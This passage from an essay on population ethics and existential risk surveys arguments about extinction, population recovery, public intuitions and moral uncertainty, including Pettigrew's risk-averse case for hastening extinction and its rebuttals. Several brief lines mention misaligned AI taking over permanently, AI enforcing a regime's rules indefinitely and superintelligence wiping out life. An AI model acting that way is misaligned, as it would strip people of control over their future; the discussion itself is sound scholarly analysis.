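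Mogensen accepts that the happier future is better but denies that we have a duty to bring it about. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper "Staking our future" explains this with a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she chooses. She is permitted to have no child, even if she could have a gloriously happy one. She is also permitted to have a mildly happy child instead of none. It is then hard to see why she mustn't have the mildly happy child when she could have had a different, gloriously happy one. If she could repeat this choice until the end of time, she would be permitted to create a mildly happy future.

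The same reasoning suggests that nobody has a duty to future people to replace GREY LOCK-IN with SURVIVAL. Living people could still object to a tyrant who imposed GREY LOCK-IN on them. But Mogensen's argument concerns only raising people's average welfare "to greater heights", and does not justify creating people who will be miserable. The non-identity problem therefore weakens the neutral case for improving decent futures more than it weakens the case for preventing terrible ones.

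Differences in population size cause further trouble, even for wide views. In the symposium, Mogensen gave an argument that he thinks he owes to Teruji Thomas, with the following welfare levels:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISERABLE | 5 | −2 | never exists | never exists |
| REPLACED | 5 | never exists | 2 | 2 |
| RENAMED | 5 | 2 | 2 | never exists |
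| COMBINED | 5 | −2 | 6 | never exists |

REPLACED seems clearly better than MISERABLE, because it replaces a miserable person with two happy ones. It is also as good as RENAMED, which has the same number of people at the same welfare levels. RENAMED and COMBINED contain the same people and both have a total of 9, so they are equally good if we rank them by total welfare. (Mogensen says COMBINED has the higher total, but a tie is enough for his argument.) But COMBINED is MISERABLE with a happy person added, so on the neutral view it is no better than MISERABLE. REPLACED is therefore no better than MISERABLE either, which Mogensen calls absurd.

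We can apply this to a smaller version of CRUEL LOCK-IN, with half a trillion later people at −20. Adding another half a trillion people at 140 would make the later total 60 trillion, matching SURVIVAL in both total and number of people. On the neutral view, adding those happy people doesn't make the outcome better, so SURVIVAL isn't better than the smaller CRUEL LOCK-IN.

Greaves and MacAskill avoid this result by assuming a future population of roughly fixed size. They need this assumption, but it may well be false, since a tyrant or an AI could easily want far more or far fewer people than a free society would have. An upper limit on the neutral range would also help avoid the result, because lives at 140 might then count as improvements.

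### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's argument for improving futures in which humanity survives doesn't depend on being neutral about happy lives. In *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he approximates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave a future worth roughly nothing. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if people avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future, which the series defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

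Suppose civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10 percent of the value it could. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it from 8 to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

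| Chance of surviving | Value if people survive | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 36 times |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 361 times |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 9,801 times |

These ratios compare two outcomes that nobody can achieve. The difference is smaller for small changes. In the first row, one extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one extra point of survival. MacAskill doubts that people know how to improve the future as effectively as they can reduce risk, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. His suggestions for improving the future include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and deciding carefully who controls space and what rights digital minds have.

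His dividing line also differs from the line between extinction and bad survival. He counts a permanent takeover by misaligned AI as a failure to survive, even if the AI keeps people alive. Preventing such a takeover can therefore be survival work in his terms and also be work that Greaves and MacAskill recommend to someone who is neutral about happy lives.

How far a future falls short of the best feasible one also depends on population ethics. If the best feasible future has ten times as many people as a more modest one, and people in both live equally well, the modest future is 10 percent as good on the total view. On the average view it is just as good, and on the neutral view, which doesn't count extra happy lives as a gain, the missing people are no loss.

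In the symposium, MacAskill described a "Common-sense Eutopia" in which a very large population flourishes in peace throughout the solar system for five billion years. A civilisation that settled every reachable star could be 10²² times as big. If value grows in proportion to size, common-sense eutopia achieves almost none of the possible value, and a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times as big, with a 90% chance of extinction, is better than a guaranteed common-sense eutopia. MacAskill finds that hard to accept. If value instead has an upper limit, he thinks common-sense eutopia probably achieves more than half of that limit, and there is much less to gain beyond survival and ordinary good government.

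Mogensen raised the more practical doubt that an improvement made now, unlike extinction, may not be permanent. Values and institutions change, so the improvement may disappear within a few centuries unless some event locks it in. MacAskill thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because AI could enforce a regime's rules indefinitely and settled star systems might be easy to defend. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

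### What one century's safety is worth

The total view seems to make extinction overwhelmingly important because the future could be so long. But it will be long only if people also survive the dangers that come later. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines this with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, every century has the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

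v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't affect later risks. It raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

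f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to protect. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting the risk from 20 to 19 percent is still worth 500 million lives. But that is one twentieth of the ten billion lives we get by taking 1 percent of the trillion later people in SURVIVAL. A project that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth a hundredth of a life.

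Later centuries might be worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them. If this century is worth v, the next 2v, the one after 3v and so on, a project that cuts risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r, where r is the risk. A 10 percent cut is then worth half as much as this century when r is 20 percent, and 50 times as much when r is 0.2 percent. Thorstad concludes in *High Risk, Low Reward* that people who stress how dangerous the world is may be helping their opponents.

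*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a study of pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill also use. In one of the study's models, spending $250 billion lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1 percent, at a cost of $18 to $50 per future life-year. If existential risk from all causes is 20 percent a century and the spending protects only the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a life-year for about $100.

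### If the danger passes

The result changes if risk is high now but later falls for good. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, after which the risk falls from r to a much lower level, s. The same project is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, and is always less than one century's value. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent:

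| Length of the danger | Later risk of 1 percent a century | Later risk of 0.01 percent a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the danger never passes, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. The total view therefore makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important only if the danger is brief and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad thinks this is probably not our situation. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence might remove other dangers, which could put us in that situation, but an AI able to keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries might also be able to keep a bad regime in power for that long.

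Thorstad's model alone doesn't settle whether preventing extinction or improving the future should come first. With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, making every century 10 percent better, including this one, is worth 0.4 centuries, four times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The ratio is still four if the danger passes, because both benefits grow with the expected length of the future. But the improvement has to last through all those centuries, while the cut in risk only has to work in this one.

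### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit's argument about the last 1 percent assumes that survivors of a terrible war would eventually replace the lost population. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether they would. They accept for the sake of argument that more good lives are better, and compare three models of how many children people have after a disaster.

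In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more land each, become richer and have more children, so the population recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, killing half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. In a third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time raising children. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that in this model, a disaster that kills more than about 13 percent of people reduces the later population by an even larger percentage, but they warn against relying on the exact results.

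Their strongest example is a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and destroys half of its factories and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same. In standard economic models, each person then has as many children as they would have had without the war, so the population stays permanently at half the size it would have been.

This would reverse Parfit's judgement. If a war that kills 99 percent of people also prevents 99 percent of the trillion later lives in SURVIVAL, it eliminates 59.4 trillion units of later welfare, and killing the last 1 percent eliminates only another 0.6 trillion.

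To compare what donors could achieve, Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a disaster by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. The ratio is 1 for both extinction and the nuclear war they consider, but close to zero for a disaster from which the population soon recovers. They assume that governments care only about people now alive and have already spent money wherever it saves the most of them. A donor who cares about every generation should then choose the danger with the highest ratio, which gives extinction no priority over that nuclear war.

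They also consider spending $5,000 on bednets to save a life and $40,000 on capital to support that person and their descendants. If the population stays larger by the same proportion forever, and 10²⁴ people will live in the future, every $100 adds about 275 billion lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for preventing pandemics.

Alexandrie and Eden don't want anyone to take the figure of 10²⁴ literally, with good reason. It depends on people settling space or creating digital minds. In such a future, the number of people might depend on energy or on how often someone copies a program, and one family's wealth in the 2020s would hardly matter. Their argument is more convincing as a warning that claims of recovery need evidence. It matters mainly to people who value extra lives, since a permanently smaller population is no loss in itself on the average or neutral view.

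### The 2025 debate

During its *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, the EA Forum asked effective altruists whether extra effort would do more good by preventing extinction or by improving futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI killed every human and conscious machines then lived well, that would count as survival.

This definition caused much confusion. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1 percent this century, because he expected some AI to outlast almost any AI catastrophe. MacAskill estimated 1 to 5 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, estimated about 90 percent, because he thought a superintelligence would probably wipe out all life and have no moral value itself. They disagreed partly about the danger and partly about whether an AI's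 survival should count.

Voters in Tremlett's discussion thread who favoured preventing extinction often said that they didn't know how to make the future better. One thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Derek Shiller favoured improving the future, arguing that most people already have reason to worry about extinction and few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Several participants rejected the choice because they thought work to prevent an AI takeover could serve both aims. A forum user called jackva similarly criticised the whole debate because few projects clearly serve one aim rather than the other.

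This complaint is fair about AI takeover. But a shelter that keeps a few people alive after a pandemic does almost nothing to prevent tyranny, and rights for digital minds do little to prevent a pandemic. The forum returned to the subject in April with Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026).

### The views compared

The next table compares LAST GENERATION and SUDDEN DEATH with SURVIVAL, where later people have lives at 60. "Bad survival" includes dull and miserable futures unless otherwise noted. One row covers the procreation asymmetry as a rule for choices. Thomas notes that this reading permits people to choose an extinct future over a good one if the choice doesn't affect anyone who would exist either way.

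| View | LAST GENERATION | SUDDEN DEATH | Priority of preventing extinction | Priority of preventing bad survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Almost as bad as SUDDEN DEATH | Terrible, mostly because of the later lives | Overwhelming if the danger soon passes for good, otherwise high | Very high; a miserable future is worse than extinction |
| Existing-people-only view | Better than survival | Worst of the three | High if the danger is near, but a chance of much longer lives can outweigh it | None, except where living people suffer |
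| Neutral view with greedy neutrality | Neither better nor worse than survival | Worse than LAST GENERATION, but not worse than survival | Unclear, because neutrality can cancel even the deaths | High if the number of people stays about the same, otherwise unclear |
| Procreation asymmetry, by simple addition | Better if anyone later would be miserable | Worse, unless enough later people would be miserable | Mainly for the sake of the living; can become negative | Very high for miserable lives |
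| Procreation asymmetry, as a rule for choices | Permissible; required on hard views | Wrong, because of what the living lose | Mainly for the sake of the living | High for miserable lives; on wide views, for dull lives too |
| Negative utilitarianism | Better than survival | Best of the three | None in principle, though there are practical reasons against causing extinction | Highest, where it means preventing suffering |
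| No good outweighs extreme suffering | Better if anyone later would suffer that much | Perhaps better too, unless the killings count separately | Low or negative | Highest for futures with extreme suffering |
| Average and variable-value views | Worse, because later people would live better | Worse still | High only if later people would live well enough | Very high; a dull future can be worse than extinction |
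| Critical level of 20 | Much worse | Slightly worse still | Very high if later lives would be above 20 | Very high; a dull future is worse than extinction |
| Critical range from 0 to 40 | Much worse | Slightly worse still | Very high if later lives would be above 40 | Very high |
| Humanity or its projects matter in themselves | Worse, if their value exceeds the small gain to the living and neutrality doesn't cancel it | Worse, with the same proviso about neutrality | High, but hardly affected by the number of later people | High if only a flourishing humanity is worth preserving |

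## Intuitions about extinction, and choosing while unsure which view is right

Philosophers defend most of these views partly by appealing to intuitions, and they often make claims about what other people think. Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the last 1 percent, and Broome thought most people regard an added life as neutral. Psychologists have since asked the public versions of both questions.

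### The last fifth of humanity

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and the 80 percent catastrophe, or between the 80 percent catastrophe and extinction. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater. Each participant saw only one version.

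| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23 percent | 19 percent |
| The victims are zebras | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 percent | 29 percent |
| A reminder to consider the long term | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77 percent | 67 percent |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the distant future unless someone mentions it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the original wording also leaves open whether the population would recover. If it stayed smaller forever, as Alexandrie and Eden think it might after a nuclear war, a total utilitarian would also choose the first difference.

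The sterilisation version is the closest of these to painless extinction. In Britain, twice as many people agreed with Parfit when nobody died, which suggests that the deaths explain much of how people answered the original question. The American increase was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Even without deaths, most people in both countries still thought the first difference was greater.

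This doesn't show that they would accept Glover's infertility pill. The pill makes up for whatever people lose by being childless, but a catastrophe that sterilises 80 percent of people leaves 6.4 billion unable to have children, many of them against their wishes. Someone who cares only about the living could therefore choose the first difference. Choosing the second difference doesn't necessarily show concern for future people either, since someone might choose it out of pity for a last generation growing old alone.

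The version with a very good future has a similar problem. Its description of extinction adds that all human knowledge and culture will be lost, so people who agreed with Parfit may have been thinking of art and science instead of happy lives.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good. Americans thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

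The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, which means 400 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Yet on average, Americans ranked reducing this risk sixth out of eight social priorities, just below law and order. The median American thought the chance would have to reach 30 percent before reducing it should be the top priority. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value didn't change people's priorities. Since 92 percent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, Americans seem to give this too low a priority, even if they care only about people alive today.

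### Adding one person

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested the neutral view more directly. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a million people with exactly neutral lives, and then to imagine adding one person who was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, adding the happy person scored 5.1 and adding the unhappy person scored 3.1. Participants therefore considered adding the happy person about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad, contrary to both the neutral view and the procreation asymmetry.

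A second experiment with 369 people showed the same pattern, whether the world started out empty or with ten billion people. Caviola and colleagues also cite a survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Only 15 percent of respondents thought the child's future suffering was relevant to the decision but its future happiness wasn't.

This is fairly strong evidence that the neutral view isn't common sense about outcomes. But the scale ran from worse through equally good to better, so someone who thinks the two worlds are too different to rank, as Sartre's student might, couldn't say so. The question also wasn't about whether anyone *ought* to create the happy person, so it doesn't test the version of neutrality that Broome left open.

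People seem to be more cautious about creating a world than about judging one. Participants judging worlds that contained only extremely happy and extremely unhappy people wanted about three happy people for every unhappy one before calling the world good overall. When researchers asked what ratio they would want before pushing a button to create such a world, the average answer was roughly 100 to 1, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. Holtug's future, with one miserable person in 100,000, easily meets both thresholds.

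Someone can also approve of adding one happy person without wanting to add trillions. Participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the description ruled out overcrowding. Their median ideal size was 1.5 million. When the civilisations were unhappy, they preferred the smaller one at every size. These preferences are closest to a variable-value view that counts misery in full, which can imply that a long future would be worse than extinction.

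### How much these judgements prove

Some participants gave contradictory answers. In one experiment, they compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst imaginable suffering, with those same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they judged the larger population better, presumably because its average happiness is higher. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether it is good to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, participants said it was bad. About a third of those asked about unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way.

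Telling people to think carefully moved their answers somewhat towards the total view. In both of Schubert and colleagues' large samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit. But a reminder about the long term covers only one of the relevant considerations, and a reminder to picture the victims might have had the opposite effect, so these results don't show that people believe the total view once they think properly. Schubert and colleagues also found that 24 of 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause agreed with Parfit. Those people may have reflected more than most, or they may have chosen the cause because they already agreed with him.

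In a summary of two evaluations of the 2022 experiments, Reinstein calls the experiments a strong start that needs follow-up. So far, the surveys weaken the neutral view more than they support the total view, because much of the neutral view's appeal came from the assumption that nearly everyone shared it.

### When one view has trillions at stake

Someone who has read all the arguments may still have to act while unsure which view is right. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine the proposal that she should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. To find an outcome's expected moral value, she multiplies its value according to each theory by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) and adds up the results.

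Suppose she has 10 percent credence in the total view and 90 percent in the neutral view. Greedy neutrality ranks neither SURVIVAL nor LAST GENERATION above the other, so it gives her no number to use, and Greaves and Ord set aside theories with gaps of this kind. She can use the simpler version that counts only people who will exist either way:

| View | Credence | Advantage of SURVIVAL over LAST GENERATION | Credence × advantage |
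|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 percent | 59.992 trillion | 5.999 trillion |
| Neutral view, simple version | 90 percent | −0.008 trillion | −0.007 trillion |

SURVIVAL wins by almost 6 trillion units, even though she is 90 percent sure it is the worse outcome. It would win as long as her credence in the total view was above 1 in 7,500. Thornley's arguments might persuade her to lower her credence in person-affecting views, but that would not change the verdict.

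Greaves and Ord's example is less extreme. The present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity avoids imminent extinction, it can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century. The sacrifice's net gain on the total view is 99 times its net loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1 percent in the total view is enough to justify it.

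They also prove a more general result. As the possible future population grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the average, variable-value and person-affecting views can favour taking the risk only by a bounded amount. So if the possible population is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view is enough to decide against taking the risk.

Critical-level views are different because their stakes grow just as fast. Credences in several such views combine into a single view whose critical level is their weighted average. Someone with 10 percent credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and 90 percent in a critical level of 65 should act as if the level were 58.5. She should still prefer SURVIVAL, where later people have 60. If her credences were 5 and 95 percent, the level would be 61.75, and she should prefer LAST GENERATION.

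### Comparing units between theories

These calculations assume that a unit of welfare for a living person is worth the same on each theory. That seems reasonable for the total view and a view that counts fewer people, since they differ only in whose welfare they count. It is much less obvious for the total and average views. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen people at level 25. The totals are 200 and 400, so with equal credence in each view, the second population has the higher expected value. But multiplying every average by a million doesn't change how the average view ranks outcomes, and it gives the first population the higher expected value.

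One proposed solution gives each theory equal influence by scoring its best available outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. In a choice between only SURVIVAL and LAST GENERATION, LAST GENERATION then wins by 0.9 to 0.1, as the neutral view recommends. If SUDDEN DEATH is also available, SURVIVAL scores 0.95 on the simple neutral view, because it is far closer to the best outcome than to the worst. LAST GENERATION scores almost zero on the total view. The overall scores are now 0.957 for SURVIVAL and 0.900 for LAST GENERATION, so the verdict on the infertility pill depends on whether killing everyone is also an option. Scoring all possible outcomes instead of only the available ones would avoid this, but it is hard to say which outcomes are possible.

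Even with a common scale, the theory with the most at stake can dominate the choice. Greaves and Ord point out that nobody should act on a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is extremely good. They think the total view is different, because an honest inquirer should give it or other critical-level views at least 1 percent credence. People sensibly insure their homes against smaller risks than that. This is a good reply when the stakes are 99 to 1. It is weaker with Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ future lives, because someone who used it would have to follow the total view even if she were almost certain it was false. Greaves and Ord accept that rejecting expected moral value for such reasons wouldn't be unreasonable.

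They also think few plausible theories could avoid being overpowered, because to do so a theory would have to favour extinction ever more strongly, without limit, as the possible future grew. Negative utilitarianism, which they don't consider, does this. On the earlier figures, SURVIVAL contains 20 trillion more units of suffering than LAST GENERATION. If a unit counts the same on both theories, someone whose credence in negative utilitarianism is more than three times her credence in the total view should prefer extinction. The view that no good can outweigh extreme suffering is even harder to include, because if we treat its stakes as infinite, even the slightest credence in it determines the choice.

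### A parliament of theories

She could instead follow the view she finds most likely. But if she has only 10 percent credence in that view, with the rest spread over many others, she may choose an option she is 90 percent sure is much worse than another.

Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain over many decisions and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives small groups something to trade.

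With 100 delegates, 10 would represent the total view and 90 the simple neutral view. The 90 would like everyone to take the infertility pill, but it gives each living person only one extra unit. The 10 care enormously about preventing that, so they could offer their votes on other questions, such as how much to spend on present health care, in return for votes against the pill. If those concessions are worth more than one unit to each living person, both groups do better by their own standards.

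The total view therefore determines the outcome on extinction without determining every other decision, and nobody has to compare units of value across theories. If the 90 delegates instead held the greedy form of the neutral view, they would have no preference between the two outcomes, and the 10 could decide the matter without offering them anything.

The parliament also has problems. Its decisions depend on what else is on the agenda and on what happens if talks fail. Delegates might threaten to support something terrible to win concessions. And nobody has shown which bargaining rule is correct, so two people with the same credences could use different rules and reach different conclusions.

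### A cautious case for extinction

Someone who is certain of the total view still doesn't know how the future will turn out. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even someone in this position needn't maximise expected value. Most people think it is permissible to prefer a guaranteed 30 units to a 50 percent chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 in expectation.

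The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this kind of caution. To value a gamble, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of the chance. The gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she takes the 30.

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can support the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, or the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life:

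| Future | Value | Present chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 percent |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. In ordinary expected value, the first donation adds about a billion happy years and the second removes about as many.

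Squaring the chances reverses the result. It cuts the weight of the long happy future from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight of the long miserable one. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation is then worth about 18 million units, and one to the Happy Future Fund does about that much harm. The Quiet End Foundation still comes out slightly ahead with less caution, if we raise chances to the power of 1.41 instead of squaring them. Someone that cautious would still take a 50 percent chance of 100 units over a certain 37.

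Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to donate to it. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the utilitarian premises, but he is neutral on that.

One of Pettigrew's suggestions is to combine the attitudes to risk of everyone a choice affects, with extra weight for the more cautious, rather than let one person's caution settle what is right for everybody. He compares the decision to one facing a lead hiker in bad weather, who has to choose whether to keep climbing for the view when some of the people roped to her would rather turn back.

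Many people would say that the hiker should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. That explanation doesn't require the hiker to adopt anyone's attitude to risk. They add that Pettigrew's suggestion breaks down when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a child born now would have a risky life and grow up cautious, while a different child born later would have a safe life and grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude would favour having waited, and the second child's would favour having taken the gamble, so Pettigrew's suggestion implies that the parents should have had the other child, whichever one they have.

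A donor who is herself cautious can ignore both objections, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that if she fears a long miserable future, she can work to prevent permanent tyranny or factory farming instead of working to bring about extinction. By Pettigrew's own numbers, the Quiet End Foundation has to raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 to lower the chance of a long miserable future by about 1 in a trillion. A project that achieved the same reduction directly would be better at any level of caution, because it would raise the chance of good futures instead of the chance of extinction.

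They also doubt that anyone could bring about a quiet end. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that this would require everyone to comply and nobody to become pregnant by accident. The remaining methods, such as war with nuclear and biological weapons, would be neither quiet nor painless. They could also leave survivors, making the long miserable future more likely.
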